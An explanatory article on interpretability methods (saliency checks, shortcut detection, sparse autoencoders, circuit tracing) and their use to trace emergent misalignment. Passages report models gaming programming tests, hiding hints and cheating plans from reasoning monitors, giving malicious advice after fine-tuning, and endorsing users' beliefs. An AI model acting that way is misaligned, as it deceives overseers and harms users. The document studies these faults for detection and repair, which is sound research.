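False alarms may arise because some methods produce much the same map whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and looked at how the map changed. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a lot. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained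 on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards, failed. In the first check, its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which draws outlines without using a model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The formula multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

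In the 2022 tests, Guided Backpropagation was the best method at highlighting the tag in models that relied on it, but also the most prone to highlighting it in models that didn't. This may be because the method mostly draws edges, so it picks out the sharp edges of a printed tag whether or not the model relies on the tag.

The check is less suitable for ranking methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two samples of noise never resemble each other. They also point out that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the later layers cannot make the lake affect the prediction. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction,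 Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain and integrated gradients.

Results can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. A developer should therefore run the check on their own model and task. A failure is a reason to test the method further, and a pass rules out only one way the map could be wrong.

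### Shortcuts that attribution exposed

Despite these results, attribution has uncovered real shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers that both did well on a popular set of photographs. For pictures of horses, one model's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed before. The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

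The neural network with the sensible horse maps recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this fault when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only when they used software to group similar maps and noticed that the aeroplane maps formed distinct clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the predictions.

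In 2020, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using positive scans from publications and websites and negative scans from a single hospital. The models lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Spain. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark a scan's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. Swapping these letters between positive and negative scans changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the models were using the letters.

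*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also reports maps that highlight annotations, tubes and monitor wires, and describes these highlights as "possibly" evidence of shortcuts. That caution is right, because maps often highlight a tag that the model does not use.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in models that other developers build on. One was PubMedCLIP, which turns medical images into lists of numbers that a simpler classifier can use. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans from the more varied of its two data sources. Attributions showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive scans as similar because both contained text annotations. The general-purpose model CLIP similarly relied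 on a logo in the corner of pictures of garbage trucks.

The same researchers examined software that detects factory defects by comparing each product with pictures of good ones. Ordinary pixel maps highlighted the defects, along with some unexplained background. When the researchers attributed the software's score to coarse and fine patterns in the image, they found that it relied on very fine detail unrelated to defects. They then resized the pictures with a better algorithm, which smooths out such detail, and the software went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%. A viewer would not have found this fault from pixel maps, because it wasn't in any particular place in the image.

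### What developers did next, and whether it worked

All of these cases come from researchers, and none describes a company repairing a product in use. In the horse and COVID-19 cases, the researchers confirmed the shortcut but did not report a repaired model. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting training scans that match the patients the model will later serve, and predicting something more clinically useful than a positive or negative test result. They also warn that testing a model at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, a model that can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray may use it to predict COVID-19, and this shortcut could work as well at the new hospital as at the original one.

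Kauffmann and colleagues repaired and retested some of their models. They removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text, and added a blurring step before two defect detectors. The post-hoc explanation revealed the problem, but repairing CLIP required access to its internals.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, repaired a model by penalising its explanations. In a public collection of skin images, about half of the harmless lesions appear next to a coloured patch, and none of the cancerous ones do. A model trained on these images learns to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Rieger and colleagues added a second term to the measure of error used in training:

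total error = prediction error + λ · explanation error

The explanation error is the importance that an attribution method assigns to the patch, and λ sets the error's weight. Training then pushes this importance towards zero.

| Model and repair | Score on ordinary test | Score under harder conditions, before repair | Score under harder conditions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks: remove text-sensitive parts | 85.0% accuracy | 80.5% (logo on every picture) | 85.0% |
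| Simple defect detector: blur the input | 0.92 F1 | 0.80 (new resizing method) | 0.93 |
| PatchCore defect detector: blur the input | 0.92 F1 | 0.85 (new resizing method) | 0.96 |
| Skin lesions: penalise the patch | 0.93 AUC | 0.87 (images without patches) | 0.89 |

(F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random cancerous lesion above a random harmless one.)

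The first three repairs reversed almost all of the damage, but the researchers report no score for a repaired PubMedCLIP, whose mistakes could affect a diagnosis.

The improvement for skin lesions was smaller, and simply leaving out the training images with patches achieved most of it, with an AUC of 0.88. An older method that penalises gradients made the model much worse (0.75), although Rieger and colleagues had to restrict its settings because it needed so much memory. Scores on patch-free images also don't directly measure how the repaired model handles a cancerous lesion next to a patch, which is the dangerous case. The software located the patches by looking for colours unlike typical white skin, so it might need changes before anyone used it on images of darker skin.

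### Confirming a suspicion and raising one

The controlled tests suggest that these methods are better at confirming faults developers already suspect than at revealing new ones. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude that explanations can identify a model's reliance on a visible signal if the user already knows about the signal.

I would qualify this in two ways.

The horse tags show that a map can lead researchers to suspect a shortcut nobody had suspected before, at least when the shortcut is visible and sits somewhere obviously irrelevant. It also helped that the researchers had a second model for comparison and software to group the maps. Editing the images or changing the test conditions then confirmed the suspicion. The maps alone could not have confirmed it, because they also highlight tags in models that ignore the tags. A developer whose map highlights a hospital tag can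 run the same kind of test by removing the tag from some scans and adding it to others.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a more recent study, found a limit to using software to group maps. It planted artefacts in medical data and applied the same clustering method that had exposed the aeroplane padding. The affected samples formed a coherent cluster but did not stand out as unusual, probably because the artefact was present at a rate of 50%. A developer who checked only the outliers would have missed the artefact. When a shortcut is that common, someone also has to examine the model's normal behaviour and recognise that part of it is wrong.

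### A language model's own reasons

Developers of language models can also ask a model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. A reason given afterwards is a post-hoc explanation in text. Reasoning written beforehand is a borderline case, because it becomes part of the input for the final answer and may influence it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut such reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

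Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put a shortcut in the prompt. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Across the shortcuts tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

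Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better, but not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the figures may not hold for later ones. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down, so models may reveal more when a task requires long planning. Internal traces can also be used to check explanations, and in one case they contradicted a model's description of how it had done a sum.

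Stated reasons can still help developers notice a fault. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that had learned during training to pass programming tests without solving the tasks. A second model caught many more of these cases when it could read the first model's reasoning, which often stated the plan openly, than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised such statements during training. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plan. Rieger and colleagues also penalised an explanation, but then checked the model's predictions on images without patches. Developers who try to repair a language model this way need a similar check of its behaviour, because cleaner reasoning may only mean that the fault is harder to see.

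## How is a computation traced inside a model?

To trace a computation, researchers divide the model's internals into parts, work out what each part responds to, estimate which parts affect the behaviour in question, and connect those parts into a circuit. They then change the parts and check whether the behaviour changes as the circuit predicts. Two very small networks show what tracing can add to ordinary testing.

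### Two networks that pass the same tests

Each network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone.

- Threshold network: 10 · ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)
- Subtraction network: 5(*a* + *b*) − 5[ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)]

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, both networks return 10 when *a* = *b* = 1 and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, their Shapley values are identical, because these depend only on the outputs for the four possible input combinations. But at *a* = *b* = 0.5, the threshold network returns 0 and the subtraction network returns 5.

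Each ReLU is a hidden unit. An engineer who ablates one unit in each network, by setting it to zero, gets these outputs:

| *a*, *b* | Either network, intact | Threshold network without its only unit | Subtraction network without ReLU(*a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the threshold network, the unit produces the output of 10. In the subtraction network, the 10 comes straight from the inputs, and the hidden units' only role is to lower the output when the inputs differ. This explains the results when both inputs are 0.5. They add up to 1, which is not enough to activate the threshold unit, and they are equal, so the subtraction network subtracts nothing.

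A tester could have found the difference by trying 0.5. But a real model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and knowing the mechanism suggests which ones to try. Other differences never show up in tests. For example, the network 10*a* − 10 · ReLU(*a* − *b*) gives the same output as the subtraction network for every input, though it has one hidden unit instead of two. This difference in structure would matter only to someone who wanted to repair the network by editing it.

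The effect of an ablation also depends on the input. At *a* = *b* = 1, removing ReLU(*a* − *b*) changes nothing because the unit already outputs zero. An engineer who tested only that input might wrongly conclude that the unit has no function.

### Why neurons are often the wrong parts

In the toy networks, each hidden unit has one function, but neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues describe a possible reason, called the superposition hypothesis. A model may encode more concepts than it has neurons by representing each one as a direction in its activations, which can involve many neurons.

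Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. If the two activations are coordinates on a plane, each concept can be an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the activations measure 1 along its arrow and −0.5 along each of the other two. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so later layers can tell the concepts apart as long as they rarely occur together. But a researcher who examined one neuron at a time would find that each neuron responds to two or three concepts.

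A language model has thousands of dimensions instead of two, so it has room for very many directions that barely overlap. But superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can mix concepts even in networks with enough neurons to keep them separate.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to look for these directions. It learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few latents chosen from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. The residual stream is a running total for each token, to which every layer of a transformer adds its results.

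From here on, let *a* stand for a list of activations. The SAE first computes how active each latent *i* is:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are weights that the SAE learns. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the latents' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant *c*:

*â* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

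averaged over a large body of text. The reconstruction term, ‖*a* − *â*‖², measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The sparsity term penalises activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying *f*ᵢ by the length of *d*ᵢ closes a loophole. Without it, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening every *d*ᵢ to match, and just as many latents would be active as before.

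The number of active latents changes in jumps, so penalising it directly would give the training algorithm no slope to follow. Penalising activity works better in training but distorts the result. Suppose a single latent with a direction of length 1 has a true strength of *s*. The SAE then minimises (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *s* − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 comes out as 4.5, and a strength of 0.4 comes out as 0.

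Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the original ones. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

### Labelling latents

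Training produces a direction for each latent but no label. To label a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and may also check which output tokens it makes more likely. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

Templeton and colleagues tested labels in two ways. First, to check whether the concept was present whenever the latent was active, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples per latent. Strong activations matched the labels well, but weak ones were less specific. For example, the bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Second, they changed the latent's activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

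It was harder to measure whether a latent is active every time its concept appears. A developer therefore can't assume that code is safe just because a latent labelled "security vulnerability" is inactive.

Labels can also be subtly wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how models add two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could check each latent on all of them. They found that some of the labels they had based on text samples alone were wrong. For instance, they had thought one latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Most concepts do not allow such a complete check.

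### Ablation, patching and steering

All three interventions change an activation and let the rest of the model run as usual. Ablation removes a part's contribution, but researchers must choose a value to replace it. Kadem and Zheng explain that using zero may create activations that never occur in normal operation, and that using the part's average value reduces this risk. The choice can change the result. In the subtraction network, ReLU(*a* − *b*) has an average value of 0.25 over the four binary inputs. When both inputs are 1, the unit is already at zero, so setting it to zero leaves the output at 10. Setting it to its average lowers the output to 8.75, which shows that the output depends on the unit staying off.

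Patching uses a value from another run. Barez and colleagues define the importance of a part *S* on an input *x* as

*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*, with *S* set to its value from the other run)

where *M* is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer. In the pneumonia case, an engineer could run the network on the record of a patient with asthma, and again on the same record with asthma removed. They could then copy one layer's activations from the run without asthma into the run with it. If the risk score rises, those activations carry information about asthma that lowers the score. Repeating this with smaller parts narrows down the location. The two records should be the same in every other respect, or the engineer won't know which difference caused the change.

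Steering adds *k* times a latent's direction *d* to the activations, and a negative *k* suppresses the latent. This shows what the latent can do, which may differ from what it did in a particular run. In the subtraction network with both inputs at 1, forcing ReLU(*a* − *b*) to 1 lowers the output from 10 to 5, even though the unit was inactive in the original run.

Interventions can also miss a part that matters. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two parts do the same job, removing one has little effect, just as removing a document from a prompt has little effect if another document contains the same fact.

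### Estimating the effect of every latent at once

Testing each part separately is practical for BERT's 144 attention heads, but not for the 2 million latents in the SAEs that OpenAI's researchers typically use. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a way to estimate the effect of ablating each latent without running the model separately for each one.

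The method starts with a completion *C* that shows the unwanted behaviour, written by the model in response to a prompt. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the model's probability of *C*, so a higher loss means that *C* is less likely. For each token of the prompt, *a* is the list of activations at a middle layer, and *ā* is the average of such lists over many other prompts. A latent's direction is *d*, and the product *a*·*d* measures how strongly the activations point along it. This simplification leaves out the SAE's encoder, so *a*·*d* may include a small contribution from other latents whose directions overlap with *d*.

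Mean ablation would replace *a*·*d* with *ā*·*d* and measure the change in loss:

Δ*L* = *L*(after replacement) − *L*(before replacement)

If Δ*L* is positive, *C* becomes less likely without the latent, so the latent was helping to produce it.

To avoid a separate run for each latent, Dupre la Tour and Mossing multiply a slope by a distance. The gradient *g* states how fast the loss changes as each activation changes, so *g*·*d* is the slope of the loss along the latent's direction. Ablation would move the activations along that direction by (*ā* − *a*)·*d*. The estimated change in loss is therefore

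δ = (*g*·*d*)((*ā* − *a*)·*d*) = −(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

One backward pass through the model gives *g* for every token, and the remaining arithmetic is cheap.

Suppose that a latent has an activation of 5 on some token and a mean of 1, and that the slope for an undesired completion is −0.2. Then

δ = −(−0.2)(5 − 1) = 0.8

However, a latent that represents the topic of the prompt might score highly for any sensible reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore also compute δ for an acceptable completion that the model wrote for the same prompt, and subtract it from the δ for the undesired one. If the slope for the acceptable completion is −0.05, its δ is 0.2 and the difference is 0.6. The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both completions and the difference comes entirely from the slopes. Ablating the latent at this token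 should reduce the ratio of the undesired completion's probability to the acceptable one's by a factor of about 1.8, since *e*^0.6 ≈ 1.8.

Latent attribution averages this difference over all tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of completions, then keeps the 100 latents with the highest averages. OpenAI's earlier method chose the latents whose activations differed most between a model before and after fine-tuning. That requires two versions of the model, and the latents that changed most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Latent attribution needs only one model, as long as that model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt.

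### Saliency for latents, and where it fails

Latent attribution applies the idea behind saliency maps to latents instead of pixels. Like integrated gradients, it combines a gradient with the distance from a baseline, here the average activation. A latent keeps roughly the same meaning across prompts, so averaging over prompts reduces noise. Averaging over pictures would mix unrelated things, because a pixel in the top left corner shows something different in each picture.

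The gradient alone would favour latents that could make the completion more likely if increased, including inactive ones. Multiplying by *a* − *ā* favours latents that actually contributed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using completions that the model itself wrote, rather than ones from a person or another model.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays about the same between the latent's actual value and its average, so it fails when the curve is nearly flat at the actual value but steep elsewhere. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of the latent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at high values. If the latent falls from its actual value of 5 to its average of 1, the output falls from 0.993 to 0.731, a drop of 0.262. But the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives an estimated drop of 0.027, about a tenth of the real one. Integrated gradients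 would recover the full drop, but they need a backward pass at every point between the two values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the simpler, single-slope estimate.

A high δ only predicts the effect of an intervention, which still has to be tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested their top 100 latents by steering with each one, sampling new completions and having GPT-5 grade them. Many of the latents changed the behaviour. Steering can show that the estimate overrated a latent, but a latent that it underrated because of a flat slope may never reach the top 100 and so may not be tested.

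### Connecting parts into a circuit

A circuit shows how important latents work together by adding the connections that a list of them leaves out. For example, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences, depends on an earlier attention head. In a small two-layer model given "ABCAB", a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "C" also carries the information that "B" came just before. When the model reaches the second "B", the induction head in the next layer uses that information to locate "C" and predicts it again.

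Barez and colleagues describe several ways to find such connections. Path patching changes only what one part of the model passes to one other part. ACDC, an automated method, works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and discarding those that make little difference. It needs a separate run for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the importance of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. Like latent attribution, it multiplies gradients by differences in activations, so its estimates are also less reliable where the gradient is near zero.

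These methods usually produce circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. It can do many unrelated things, so knowing that it matters may not explain much.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues build circuits from latents instead. An SAE is not ideal for this because it describes the activations at one point in the model, not the computation between points. They therefore use a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a few active latents, so it can replace the block. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes circuits shorter. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, versus 3.7 when each layer had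 its own transcoder.

Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model and tested it on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

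To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make a local replacement model with two further changes. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token of that prompt. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the model's activations, at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

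An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the corrections (known as error nodes) and the likely output tokens. The strength of a connection from latent *s* to latent *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *f*ₛ · *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *f*ₛ is the activity of *s*, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of *t* on this prompt. With the attention weights fixed, these contributions simply add up. If a latent receives 3 from one latent, 2 from another and 1 from an error node, its total input is 6. Flat slopes are not a problem for these direct connections, but only because the replacement model has made them linear.

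Error nodes represent the part of the MLP blocks' output that the transcoder did not reproduce. They influence other nodes but have no incoming connections, so the trace stops when it reaches one. In the example, one sixth of the latent's input would be unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware after the letters of the request had been scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the latents related to refusal.

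Fixing the attention weights also limits the graph, which shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. When the researchers asked the model for the year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents on option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

### Reading and testing a graph

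A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software prunes the nodes with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so researchers group them by hand. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different ways. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered here.

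Researchers then test the graph on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Ameisen and colleagues used the same model to study the sum 36 + 59. In the graph for this sum, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95.

To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of selected latents' activity, a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, which is good evidence that the two paths are separate. The experiment is not good evidence for any exact account of how the last-digit path works. The answer 98 could mean that the model had added 9 to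 itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but then suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

The researchers also tested how well the graphs predicted the effects of ablating latents on other latents. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked all the effects correctly. Predictions were worse for effects many layers away.

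Researchers can also test whether a whole circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the circuit with values from a different run. Barez and colleagues report that small circuits rarely pass both tests and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. An engineer who disables such a circuit should therefore check whether the behaviour returns by another route.

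### What each step requires

Every step requires access to the model's activations, and most require its weights as well. The computing and labour vary much more.

| Step | Access | Computing | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train an SAE or transcoder | Activations on a large body of text | Very high, but only once per model | Engineering and tuning |
| Label latents | Activations on many texts | A rating model reads many examples per latent | Checking labels by hand |
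| Ablate or patch | Ability to change activations | One run per part and input | Choosing good comparison inputs |
| Latent attribution | Gradients and a trained SAE | One forward and one backward pass per completion | Collecting good and bad completions |
| Attribution graph | Gradients and a trained transcoder | One backward pass per node traced | Hours of reading and grouping |
| Steering | Ability to change activations | Many new completions per latent | Setting criteria for grading |

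Training the transcoder usually takes the most computation of any step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents, for a model with 2 billion parameters, takes about 210 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. One with 5 million latents, for a model with 9 billion parameters, takes about 3,844 hours, or 20 days on eight chips. Many commercial models are much larger. Developers can use a trained transcoder for any number of prompts.

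Building a graph takes more computation for longer prompts. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active latents per token, so a full graph of a 50-token prompt would need almost 12,000 backward passes. To save time, researchers can start from the output and trace only the most influential latents.

When Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, it reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A developer might reasonably spend that long on one serious failure, but not on every failure in a large test. Latent attribution suits larger investigations better, because software can average over many completions and people need only examine the top-ranked latents. However, it doesn't show how those latents interact.

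People outside the large AI companies can do some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, for making attribution graphs of popular models with public weights. The library works with transcoders that someone has already trained, so users can skip training them, the step that takes the most compute. Users can also set latents to any value and see how the output changes. They can't use the library on a model whose weights are secret unless the developer grants access to its internals.

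## What have internal traces shown developers, and have they prevented failures?

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Behavioural tests revealed this effect, known as emergent misalignment, before anyone had looked inside the model, but they did not explain why training on insecure code made the model malicious.

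### How OpenAI traced emergent misalignment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first tested how widely the effect occurs. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to spot errors in training data.

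The researchers scored a model by asking it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model then counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of the base model. They compared each latent's average activity on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increase. They then steered the original model with each one, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. They worked out what these ten latents represented only after selecting them, by reading the texts that activated them.

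The latent with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made those models less misaligned. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

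Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text. A toxic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so strengthening that character lowers the error on the fine-tuning examples. But such a character also does many other things that don't appear in the examples. The written reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, provides some independent support for this idea. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the reasoning sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy persona". Researchers could have reached the same idea by reading this reasoning, but they could not have done so with GPT-4o, which answers without written reasoning.

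The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, reports that subtracting the latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how the latents interact may require circuits.

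### The repair did not need the latent

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of them respond to explanations, advice or answers to questions. The one that fell most is normally very active where the assistant's reply begins, so the researchers called it the "assistant persona" latent. Restoring it reduced misalignment more than restoring any of the others. Suppressing most of those others in the original model did little damage. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen a harmful character and weaken the helpful one that normally suppresses it.

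Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler repair. They took the model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on a small number of correct answers.

| Intervention | Uses latents? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the toxic persona latent | Yes | Almost none after insecure code; more remains after bad legal information |
| Add the assistant persona latent | Yes | Below 1% in every misaligned model tested |
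| Fine-tune on about 120 examples of secure code | No | About 0.1% |
| Fine-tune on a similar number of correct health answers | No | About 0.5% |

The model fine-tuned on health answers had mostly stopped being malicious, but it was still more likely to show the original fault, writing insecure code, than the model fine-tuned on secure code. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps, which a developer who checked only the 44 questions would have missed.

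Behavioural tests detected the fault and were used to check the repair, which needed only ordinary training data. The latents helped locate the cause, but a developer with access to the training data could also have found which data was responsible by comparing models trained on correct and incorrect answers. That comparison could not have shown why training on wrong answers about cars leads a model to give advice about robbing banks.

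### A possible early warning

The toxic persona latent may be more useful for noticing misalignment early. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment first appeared in their tests when 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code examples, were bad. But the latent's activity was already substantially higher at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat at programming tasks, which scored zero on the 44 questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

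Inspecting the data could also have given an early warning. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one, although anyone who isn't a doctor might miss subtly wrong health advice. A larger and more varied set of test questions might also have detected the change sooner, since a score of zero on 44 questions is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

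The researchers knew which latent to watch because they had found it in models that were already misbehaving. So they repeated the comparison without the 44 questions, measuring only how the latents' activity changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone reading the labels might have become suspicious, but the researchers did not test whether a person unaware of the fault would pick those four.

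They also point out that their task was relatively easy. The fault was obvious, another model could grade it, and the two models being compared differed only by a brief fine-tuning on narrow data. Ordinary development changes far more of a model at once, so the relevant latents may not stand out.

### One latent behind two faults

In two case studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested latent attribution against OpenAI's older method, which compares latents' activity before and after fine-tuning. For a model that had become misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, they collected 35 pairs of bad and acceptable answers. For a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, they collected 148 pairs.

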